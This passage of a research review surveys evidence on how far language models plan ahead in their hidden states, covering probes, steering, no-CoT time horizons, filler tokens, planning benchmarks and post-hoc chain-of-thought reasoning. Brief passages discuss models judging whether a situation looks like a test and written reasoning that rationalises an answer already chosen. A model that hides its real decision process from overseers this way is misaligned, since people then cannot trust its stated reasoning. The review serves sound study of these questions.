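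$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose A and B each have two equally common codes. If the codes always match, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match three times out of four, it is 0.19 bits, and if they match half the time, it is zero. The values depend on the number of codes, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare them only within the same task.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models on tasks including an artificial grammar and path-finding. In sentences from the grammar, the information that the prompt shared with later choices fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the path-finding task, the model had to write a route between two fixed nodes. On short routes, the prompt's hidden states shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate node than with the choice of the first. The researchers suggest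 that the model works backwards from the goal. On longer routes, the shared information also stayed fairly high for later nodes.

This is good evidence that the horizon depends on the task, but it doesn't show that the model chose the later nodes in advance. Because both codes depend on the same graph, they could share information even if the model worked out the second node from the connections only when it got there. The researchers don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they didn't intervene on the hidden states.

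They also looked for traces of routes the model could have taken but didn't. Each graph had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. For graphs the model solved, they divided the information about the unused correct route by the information about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the hidden states contained more information about the unused route than about the decoy.

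| Training | Ratio, short routes | Accuracy, short routes | Ratio, long routes | Accuracy, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this branch awareness. The decoy is a better baseline than chance because it is also a path in the graph. However, a model that traces connections back from the goal would reach both correct routes and could miss the decoy. It could therefore represent the unused route without comparing it with the one it used. The two correct routes are also equally good, so this experiment can't show a model rejecting an option because of its consequences.

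### Events in a story

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, include the text-only comparison that Dong and colleagues lacked. They had four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model then marked 23,355 important events, about 12 per story, and labelled each with one or more kinds of change: within a character, between characters, or in the world of the story. Three people checked a sample of 30 stories, and a majority accepted 92% of the marked events.

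At the end of each event, a linear probe predicted the labels of the events still to come. Jung and colleagues scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the probe ranks events that have a label above those that don't. They compared it with two kinds of baseline. The first always predicts each label's frequency in the training stories. The second makes predictions from the text of the story so far, using vectors produced by a separate model.

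| Model | Gain over label frequencies, next event | Gain over the better text predictor, next event | Events ahead with an unbroken gain over label frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.229 | 0.090 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.213 | 0.041 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.282 | 0.081 | 9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.190 | 0.081 | 4 |

The models' internal representations seem to reach at least four events ahead when the baseline is label frequencies alone, but their advantage over the text predictors is reliable only for the next event. After two sisters quarrel over a will, for example, a reader can guess that their relationship will change again at some point, and a probe may detect no more than that.

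Looking even one event ahead reaches much further than planning a rhyme. Events were on average 344 characters apart, or about 85 tokens at four characters per token. But the probe predicts only the kind of event, which is far less specific than a planned word. Jung and colleagues also acknowledge that a better text predictor might perform as well as the probe.

They then tried to change the events in 100 stories by adding a direction to OLMo's hidden states at every token, which they derived from the probe for changes between characters. At the second-highest strength, adding the direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. At the highest strength, the effects were larger (26 and 33 points), but 7 of the 100 stories with the added direction contained no events.

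The direction can affect what happens in a story, but this doesn't show that OLMo had planned the next event. A constant push could just make the model write more about relationships at every moment. A better test would change the hidden state only at the end of one event and then check the next. Gemma's results also call for caution, because the probes predicted its events best, yet in a pilot, pushing in either direction reduced the share of changes between characters at higher strengths. Many of the stories also degenerated.

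### Plans that firm up as the model writes

Dong and colleagues' probes improved towards the end of a response. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer an explanation of why plans might become firmer as a model writes. If s is a possible response and I is the text so far, then

$$P(s\mid I)\propto P(I\mid s)\,P(s).$$

They argue that human-written text differs slightly from model-written text, so the model is at first uncertain which responses suit the prompt and relies heavily on P(s), its general expectations about responses. As its own words accumulate, the context becomes more familiar and the first factor narrows the possibilities. On this account, an early hidden state may fail to predict later tokens because the plan has changed since then.

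In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B guessed the heights of random British adults. Each model wrote 69 lists of 60 guesses, and each list began with a different number. Regressions on the models' hidden states predicted the next few numbers much better than distant ones. But predictions eight tokens ahead, or about three numbers, improved as the list went on. The share of variance they explained rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and approached 1 for Qwen.

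A simpler explanation is that the lists became repetitive. The models always chose the most likely token, which often produces repeated patterns, and these are easy to predict without a plan, like the even numbers in Hanna and Ameisen's example. Yan and colleagues don't compare their regressions with predictions from the previous numbers alone. They also report how well the regressions fit the 69 lists, not how well they predict new ones. Because each hidden state contains thousands of values, a regression could fit 69 lists closely and still predict new ones poorly.

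A second experiment tested whether the models' own text improves their first steps. The models saw 64 numbers from a bell curve and continued the list, and their first numbers were often too low. Yan and colleagues then gave them these continuations as examples in place of the original numbers. For Llama, this moved the first number significantly closer to the true mean in three of seven conditions (for example, from −1.9 to 9.4 when the mean was 10) and significantly further away in two. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was significant.

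The evidence that a model's plans become more definite as the text grows is weak. A longer text rules out more continuations, so we would expect later parts to become more predictable even if the model planned no more than before. Also, neither experiment intervened on the hidden states.

### What else can make a probe succeed

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) gives three explanations for a probe that finds a possible future in a model's hidden states. The model may have worked out that future before answering, which comes closest to a plan. It may represent only facts about its environment from which the future follows. Or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the future from other information. A fourth explanation applies when the probe predicts success or failure. If the hidden state indicates that a task is easy, a probe can predict success without any information about how the model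 will do it.

Sion's experiments show how hard it is to tell whether a probe has detected planning or only information from the prompt. Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small graph and chose between two routes, A and B. Sion tried to decode part of the route that the model was about to reject. The first version of the target coincided with the lowest reward in the prompt, so a probe could have decoded it even if the model had not worked through either route.

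With a different target, the probe was right on both of two related graphs in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice. Little can be concluded about Gemma from this failure, because the probe couldn't identify even labels that appeared in the prompt. An improved probe was right on 69% of pairs in development data, but at that depth each graph had only two candidates, one on each route. Identifying the candidate on the chosen route and picking the other one worked better, at 82%.

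Sion's last design blocks this trick. The rejected route now forks, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. In a second graph, the two branches swap roles, while the model's choice and the candidate labels stay the same. An answer based only on the choice and the labels must therefore be the same for both graphs, so it is right exactly half the time.

In the strictest version, where the hidden states at the candidate labels were also identical in both graphs, the probe was right about the rejected route 52.1% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. It was right about the fork on the chosen route 75.6% of the time, though under less strict conditions. When the hidden states at the labels could differ, accuracy on the rejected route rose to 70.3%. Sion treats these results as exploratory and doesn't conclude that Gemma lacks a representation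 of the rejected route.

The Gemma results make it harder to generalise from the traces of unused routes that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found. Their models learned only path-finding, and the unused route was as good as the chosen one. Gemma is a general language model, and the route it didn't take was worse. Traces of unused options may therefore be common only in some models or for some kinds of choice.

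### Coding agents as a test case

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) reports the longest reach. The researchers recorded the hidden states of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, during 22,714 attempts to fix or extend real software. In each step, the agent wrote a response, sometimes with an edit, and received the output of its tools. The median attempt took 52 steps. The researchers tested the program after every edit and trained linear probes to predict from a hidden state whether the program would pass its tests a given number of steps later.

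Accuracy here is the chance that a probe scores a random passing case higher than a random failing one. Guessing gives 0.50. The table shows approximate results for Laguna-XS.2, using the best layer, on two collections of tasks.

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues call this reach the agent's latent programming horizon and estimate it at roughly 25 steps. Their only baseline was a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels, which scored 0.50. Beating this baseline shows that the hidden states contain some information about the outcome, but any of the four explanations could account for it.

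| Explanation | What the hidden state would contain | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The edit that the agent is going to make | Change this representation and see whether the edit changes |
| Knowledge of the environment | The state of the current program | Look only at cases where the test result changes in between |
| Task difficulty | Signs that the task is easy or hard | Compare attempts at the same task that turn out differently |
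| The probe's own learning | Traces of error messages and test output that the probe combines | Compare the probe with a predictor that reads the same transcript |

Knowledge of the current program probably explains part of the result. The median attempt contained only two edits, and the program keeps its label until the next edit, so the program 25 steps ahead may be the one the agent already has. If, for illustration, the test result stayed the same over 25 steps in 70% of cases, a probe that could read only the current result would predict the later one correctly 70% of the time. Reliance on the current program would also explain why accuracy falls steeply at first, as more edits come between the hidden state and the outcome.

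Task difficulty could explain why accuracy then levels off above chance, since a task's difficulty doesn't change during an attempt. Silva and colleagues kept all attempts at a task in the same part of the data, so the probes couldn't memorise which tasks were easy, but the probes could still have learned what easy tasks look like. The paper cites Cencerrado and colleagues, whose probes predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. Silva and colleagues ran up to ten attempts at each task, so they could test this explanation with their existing data.

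Some of the other probes may rely on surface cues. On SWE-Bench Pro, which contains several programming languages, a probe on Laguna's first layer predicted whether the current code was well formed almost as well as one on the best layer (0.76 against 0.78). A single layer is unlikely to have checked the syntax of a whole program, so the probe may mostly have recognised the language. Surface cues explain less of the probes' success at predicting test results, where the first layer scored 0.59 and the best layer 0.73.

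Silva and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the agents use this information, and suggest steering along a probe's direction to test this. But "the program will pass its tests" doesn't specify which edit to make, so if steering improved the code, the agent might just have become more careful.

A more decisive experiment would use a bug with two good fixes. For example, if a function crashes on an empty list, the check for an empty list could go in the function or in the code that calls it. Researchers would run the agent many times and collect hidden states from before it mentioned either fix. They would subtract the average for one fix from the average for the other, then add the difference to the hidden state at a single step of a new attempt. If the agent has an internal plan, it should switch to the other fix. Its steps before making the fix should change too. For example,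 it might open the file that contains the calling code. Together, these changes would meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. Adding a random vector of the same size shouldn't have this effect.

The agent might still write down its new plan one step after the intervention and then follow that text. To rule this out, the researchers would repeat the experiment but make the agent reproduce its original attempt word for word until just before the edit. The changed hidden states would remain available through attention. If the edit still moved, the plan must have lasted in the hidden states. If it moved only when the agent could write freely, the plan probably affected the edit through the text.

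## How much models work out without writing it down

Testing an agent that can take notes at every step shows little about what its hidden states could do alone. A more direct test is to stop a model from writing any reasoning and see which questions it still gets right. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, describes such a test of 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. "No-CoT" means without a chain of thought. The questions cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-related topics such as scheming. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from reasoning in text before they answered.

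### A horizon of three minutes

To put such different questions on one scale, Ward and colleagues estimated how long each would take a person with pencil, paper and a calculator. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of human times. For each model, they then fitted a logistic curve to its success rate, which we can write as

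$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}.$$

Here t is the human time, β sets how quickly the success rate falls as t increases, and h is the model's 50% horizon, the human time at which it answers half the questions correctly. With a horizon of three minutes and β = 1 (an invented value), a model would answer 88% of 45-second questions and 12% of 12-minute questions correctly.

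Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5's horizon is about three minutes, and the horizon of the best models has doubled every 373 days since 2019. An earlier METR study by Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 182 days for agents that could write out their reasoning on software tasks. Over two years, the horizon grows about 4-fold at the first rate and about 16-fold at the second. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which they say has produced most of the gains since GPT-4.

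That explanation is plausible, but the 95% interval for their own doubling time is 167 to 691 days, which includes 182. The two studies also used different tasks. METR's more recent figure of tenfold growth a year, or doubling about every 110 days, is outside the interval and makes the explanation more convincing.

Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty in tokens. They gave each question to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, eight times and counted the tokens in the shortest reasoning that led to a correct answer. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon doubles every 437 days (95% interval, 341 to 571). The interval is narrower partly because it leaves out uncertainty in the token counts.

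### Minutes are not steps

A three-minute horizon doesn't mean that a model can carry out three minutes' worth of dependent steps in its hidden states. A person might take three minutes to add up 32 numbers, doing 31 additions one after another, but a network can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and finish in five rounds. Other questions take a long time because people have to reconstruct a fact or method that the model can recall at once. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test recall, though they think the overall figure mostly tracks reasoning.

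Another complication is that some of the benchmarks ask for answers longer than one token. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that an answer of m tokens still takes m forward passes. If the answer is a computer program, its first lines can serve as working for the later ones.

Tests that count dependent steps give much smaller numbers. On star graphs, GPT-5.4 reached at most seven steps with its written reasoning switched off, and a person could probably trace seven connections in well under three minutes. *SanSi* (2026) uses "liar chains", puzzles in which each speaker calls someone else honest or a liar, and the model has to work out whether the final speaker is honest. Half the statements in each puzzle are irrelevant. Qwen3.5-4B was trained on chains of up to eight steps but stayed above 75% accuracy only on chains of up to three.

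SanSi, a smaller looped model, also managed three steps after one loop, then six after two and eleven after four. Eleven steps is longer than any chain in its training. On a second task, which involves swapping objects, it managed two steps after one loop and nine after eight. So extra loops can let a model work through more steps in a way that extra parameters don't, at least on these puzzles.

This may help to explain the results of GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly loops part of its network. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon on the same benchmarks at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. At the earlier rate of growth, the horizon would have taken two to four years to get there from three minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra answers nearly everything in the set, so there are few failures to help locate the task length at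 which it succeeds half the time. But the UK's AI Security Institute arrived at a similar figure, 30 minutes, using only mathematics problems. Astra also improved clearly on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as following a chain of look-ups, so better recall can't explain the whole increase. However, Astra differs from earlier models in other ways besides looping, and these results don't show which differences caused the improvement.

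Safety depends on which decisions a model can make within its horizon. Ward and colleagues thought that three minutes might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to work out a long-term plan for gaining power. They expected horizons of about 25 minutes by 2030, and Astra may already have reached that. Their method measures what a model could do without writing, but many models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The method may also underestimate this ability, since reasoning models have had little practice at answering immediately.

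### Two facts in one pass

Questions that combine facts show why a fixed number of layers matters. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a network has to identify Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models often fail such two-hop questions even when they can answer each half separately. In some failures, the network identifies the intermediate person (Wonder, in this example), but its higher layers don't use that information.

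One explanation is that the network identifies the first fact too late to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network recalls family relationships in layers 15 to 25. If it identifies Wonder only at layer 30, it has already passed the layers that could have supplied his mother's name. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes a test of this idea by Biran and colleagues, who copied hidden states from later layers into earlier ones and let the network continue. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Writing "Stevie Wonder" in a chain of thought has much the same effect.

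### What a row of dots can do

A row of dots between the question and the answer feeds no useful information back into the model's bottom layer. In the 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues, replacing written reasoning with dots didn't help. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that, with suitable training, transformers can learn to use such filler tokens on problems whose parts they can solve in parallel. More recently, Ryan Greenblatt found that several commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5, benefit from filler without any special training. According to Brauer and colleagues, Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34% when 300 counting tokens came before the answer.

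Brauer and colleagues studied the effect in two open models, whose hidden states they could examine. The table shows accuracy with and without filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts added | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Two-hop letter question | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
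| System of equations | Several unknowns, solved in turn | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well on the first task. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, because those positions can't attend to the later question. The effect isn't universal, since Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter questions and not at all on addition.

The extra positions give the network more room to work in parallel. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers, the first number was most readable in the hidden states of the first few dots, and the second in those of later dots. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both atomic numbers were usually still readable, so it had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

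Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on these hidden states by using pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts. They replaced the stored keys and values at 100 dots in one run with those from the other. The other question's answer then rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model gave that answer 13% of the time, so the dots carry some but not all of the information.

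When the model solved the equations with filler dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as when it answered at once, only spread over more positions. In ordinary written reasoning, by contrast, each value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it. The filler therefore didn't work as a silent chain of thought. It adds no depth, so it can't support a chain that needs more layers than the network has. The large gains on equations suggest that extra positions can still make each step in a short chain more reliable, which may also be why filler helps Gemini with three-hop questions.

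### Planning benchmarks, then and now

Planning benchmarks test a different ability, because the model has to write out a whole sequence of actions. The best-known set, *PlanBench* (2022), includes Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving stacked blocks into a target arrangement. Early results were poor, even for GPT-4. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that the best model without special training in reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.5% of the Blocksworld problems but did very badly when the actions and objects had meaningless names.

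OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes a long chain of thought before answering, changed this. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that the model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random names. These problems have at most five blocks and need no more than 16 steps. Newer models solve nearly all of the benchmark. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without help on four parts of PlanBench, two of which use obscured names.

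Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions of over 1,000 steps, and checked every plan with a program. The models had no access to tools.

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
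| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

The claim that language models can't solve planning problems no longer holds. The results also bear on Kambhampati's argument that models retrieve something close to a known answer. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure despite the random names. It lost 7 of 104 solutions (7%) in those domains and 7 of 141 (5%) in the other four. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost a far larger share in the other four.

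Changing the names in a problem still affects how well some models plan. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced more and more of the names in Blocksworld problems without changing the problems' structure. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%, mostly because the model wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible in the current state.

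High scores don't necessarily require search either. Gemini often solved Blocksworld by putting every block on the table and then building the target from scratch. This always works and takes at most two moves per block, so the model can choose its first moves without comparing alternatives. It was weaker in Sokoban, solving 15 of 45 problems while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. *SokoBench* (Monti et al., 2026) also found that reasoning models got steadily worse on simplified Sokoban puzzles that need more than 25 moves.

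Models also fall short on other recent benchmarks. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) tests single parts of planning, such as identifying which actions are possible in a given state, and nearly all the models tested scored below 65%. On *PlanBench-XL* (2026), where an agent has to navigate a very large set of tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% and GPT-5.4 scored 52%. These results don't include GPT-6 Astra.

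The models with the best planning scores reason in writing, sometimes at great length. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the problems with random names than on the ordinary ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. The benchmarks therefore provide strong evidence of written planning but little evidence about how much a model plans in its hidden states.

### How much of the chain the model has fixed in advance

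A model that writes a long chain of thought could still be following a plan it formed beforehand. Xu et al., a different group from the one that ran the star-graph experiments, looked for such plans on 12 tasks in Qwen3-32B and in a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. They tested whether probes could predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer at each token of the reasoning.

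In one task, the model has to determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. It goes through the list in writing, keeping count. The table shows the average probability that the probe assigned to the correct answer as the smaller model neared the end.

| Position in the written count | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Three digits still to count | 0.49 |
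| Two digits still to count | 0.51 |
| One digit still to count | 0.51 |
| All digits counted | 0.97 |

With one digit left, the model needed only to add it to the running count. That digit was already in the prompt, yet the probe found no sign that the model had added it. Qwen3-32B gave almost the same results. On another task, which asks whether a path connects two points, the answer became readable only once the model had traced a complete path or cycle in its written reasoning.

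The probes also found little sign that the models plan their reasoning steps in advance. For the smaller model, the probe's top five guesses included the actual token more than half the time for the next two positions. Accuracy then fell, except on tasks with very regular reasoning. On most tasks, the probes could not reliably predict the total length of the reasoning. They could on the counting task, but there the length depends on the length of the list, which is in the prompt.

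On questions about common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. Xu et al. call this a gist and doubt that it reflects a plan. On almost all tasks, these early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to respond at once, though a weak probe could also explain the lower accuracy.

The early signal was still useful for deciding when to skip the reasoning. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped it on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and on none of the counting problems. Average accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

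### When the answer comes first

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared easy and hard questions in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used three methods to find out what the model would answer while it was still partway through its reasoning: a probe read its hidden states, a prompt forced it to answer immediately, and a second language model read the text so far and judged whether the first had settled on an answer.

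On MMLU, which mostly tests factual recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between how fast the probe and the reader improved was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model may also have written some of its reasoning on hard questions after it already had an answer.

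This evidence is stronger than a probe alone would provide, because the forced answers show that the model can act on what it has worked out so far. Which questions are easy also depends on the model. Among versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, larger models' final answers to MMLU questions were easier to read at the start of the reasoning.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, applied probes just before the reasoning began. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 9B. The last column shows how well the probe predicted the model's final answer, on the same scale Silva and colleagues used, where guessing gives 0.5.

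| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe's advance predictions were less accurate on tasks where the written reasoning helped more. We would expect this if on the first two tasks the model mostly decides before writing its reasoning, while on the last it works out much of the answer as it writes.

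When Cox and colleagues then steered their models towards the opposite answer, the answer often changed. The reasoning sometimes changed to match, for example by asserting that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Because they steered at every token of the response, the experiment shows that the direction can control the answer, but not that the state before the reasoning had already determined it. Later reasoning can also change an early answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning on the anachronism questions with a misleading argument, every model changed more than half of its correct answers.

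Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict, before the first reasoning token, whether two reasoning models would call a tool. The probes scored above 0.9 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the models often wrote a justification for the new choice. For example, when a steered model was asked to play the song "Baby Shark" and had only a volume control available, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

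These probes may have partly detected information in the request rather than a decision by the model. In one of the two benchmarks, some prompts offer no tools, and a probe could learn to recognise those prompts. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes on a model's hidden states with a predictor that reads only the text, in a task where the model chooses whether to act or abstain. The text predictor scored 0.63. The probes scored about the same (0.64 to 0.68) through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end, so the model seems to have decided late in that task.

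A probe for the answer can also succeed simply because the model is about to write that word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B weighs several candidates by name. They took hidden states from just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it hadn't yet named the right one. A probe could identify the next name 96.6% of the time, but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. Accuracy for the eventual answer rose only near the end, from chance level 16 tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion to 85.7% one token before.

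Han and colleagues got the opposite result for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. They changed the model, the task and the probe all at once, so they can't say which made the difference. But both results match the pattern in the other studies, where answers become readable early for recall questions and late for multi-step puzzles.

Even on easy questions, a model that has settled on option C before writing its first word may not yet represent any of the arguments it will give for C. To show that it had planned those arguments, researchers would have to find one of them in the hidden states early on, change it, and see the written reasoning lead up to a different argument.

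## What the distinction between fast and slow thinking amounts to in a learned system

A model that settles on an answer at once and then writes a page of arguments for it resembles a person who answers on a hunch and looks for reasons afterwards. AI researchers have borrowed terms from psychologists' theories about such cases. *Learning to Play* (2026), for example, relates machine learning to fast "System 1" thinking and planning to slow "System 2" thinking. Whether these terms explain anything about a language model depends on what they mean, which psychologists dispute even for people.

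### The theory about people

Suppose a bat and a ball together cost 110 cents, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think of 10, which would make the bat 110 cents and the total 120. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman attributes such quick answers to System 1, which works automatically and with little effort, and the checking of them to System 2, which takes effort and concentration. *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition* (2023) reports that researchers usually also describe System 2 as rational and as using explicit propositions. They say it needs working memory, the small store for whatever a person is currently thinking about, and can override System 1 when the automatic answer looks risky.

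A process could have some of these properties without the others. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) therefore defines two types of process more narrowly. A Type 1 process runs by itself once something triggers it and doesn't need working memory. A Type 2 process needs working memory and lets people reason about hypothetical situations, which they have to keep separate from the real one. Type 2 processes tend to be slower, but speed isn't part of the definition.

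The distinction between fast and slow thinking isn't defined by accuracy either. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Evans and Stanovich consider it a fallacy about their theory that Type 1 (fast) thinking is bad and Type 2 (slow) thinking gives correct answers. Some people may have good intuitions even about statistics. Thompson (2018) found that statistical information interfered with belief-based judgments in people with high cognitive capacity, which suggests that they may find probabilities more intuitive than stereotypes.

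Critics doubt that there are two types of thinking. Evans (2008) observed that authors describe the two systems in remarkably consistent terms, but this doesn't show that the properties they assign to each system occur together. *The Mythical Number Two* (Melnikoff and Bargh, 2018) argues that these properties often occur separately. A process can be conscious or unconscious, intentional or unintentional, efficient or demanding, and controllable or uncontrollable, which allows 16 combinations. Driving a familiar route, for example, is intentional but takes little effort.

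Other critics target the narrower theory, in which Type 1 supplies a default answer and Type 2 may intervene. *Only One?* (2013) objects that this looks much like a single-process theory. Mercier and Sperber, whose work is discussed in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, argue that reasoning itself consists of intuitions about reasons, and that people reason mainly to justify themselves, convince others and evaluate other people's arguments.

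De Neys (2023) raises a different problem in *Advancing Theorizing about Fast-and-Slow Thinking*. It seems that a person must already be deliberating to notice that the bat-and-ball question needs deliberation. De Neys proposes that System 1 can produce both the right answer and the tempting one, and that deliberation starts when the two are about equally strong. A person could then sense that something is wrong with "10 cents" before working out why.

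### Stored values and predicted consequences

Research on animal learning offers a related distinction that is easier to test. *MTMT* (2024) cites a 2005 paper by Daw and colleagues for evidence that the brain has several systems for choosing actions, including one associated with the prefrontal cortex and one with the dorsolateral striatum. Daw and colleagues call the prefrontal system model-based, meaning that it uses knowledge of what each action leads to, and the striatal system model-free.

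A model-free system stores a value Q for each action a in each situation s, and adjusts it after every outcome:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big].$$

Here r is the reward, s′ the next situation, γ the weight given to later rewards and α the learning rate. A model-based system works out the value when it needs it:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

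P is the probability of each next situation, and R is what the outcome is worth now.

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and an experimenter makes the food unpleasant while the rat is away from the lever. A model-based rat won't press the lever again, because it predicts food that it no longer wants. A model-free rat still has the old value for pressing. If that value is 1, the new reward is 0 and the learning rate α is 0.1, the value falls only to 0.9 after one press and to 0.35 after ten. In experiments, rats tend to stop pressing after moderate training but continue after extensive training. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever system's estimates are less uncertain.

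This is close to Millidge's contrast between direct and amortised optimisation. It concerns what a system computes, not whether the computation is fast, conscious or accurate.

### A forward pass as fast, a chain of thought as slow

Researchers who apply the theory to language models most often treat a single forward pass as System 1 and a chain of thought as System 2. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, tested an early version of this idea with 150 puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer, including new versions of the bat-and-ball question.

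| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The two ChatGPT models wrote out their reasoning on most of the puzzles, while the older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, didn't. To see whether this explained the difference, Hagendorff and colleagues told the older model to use algebra. It then gave the tempting answer 29% of the time instead of 80%, but its accuracy rose only to 28%, because it made more mistakes of other kinds. When they told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer without reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%.

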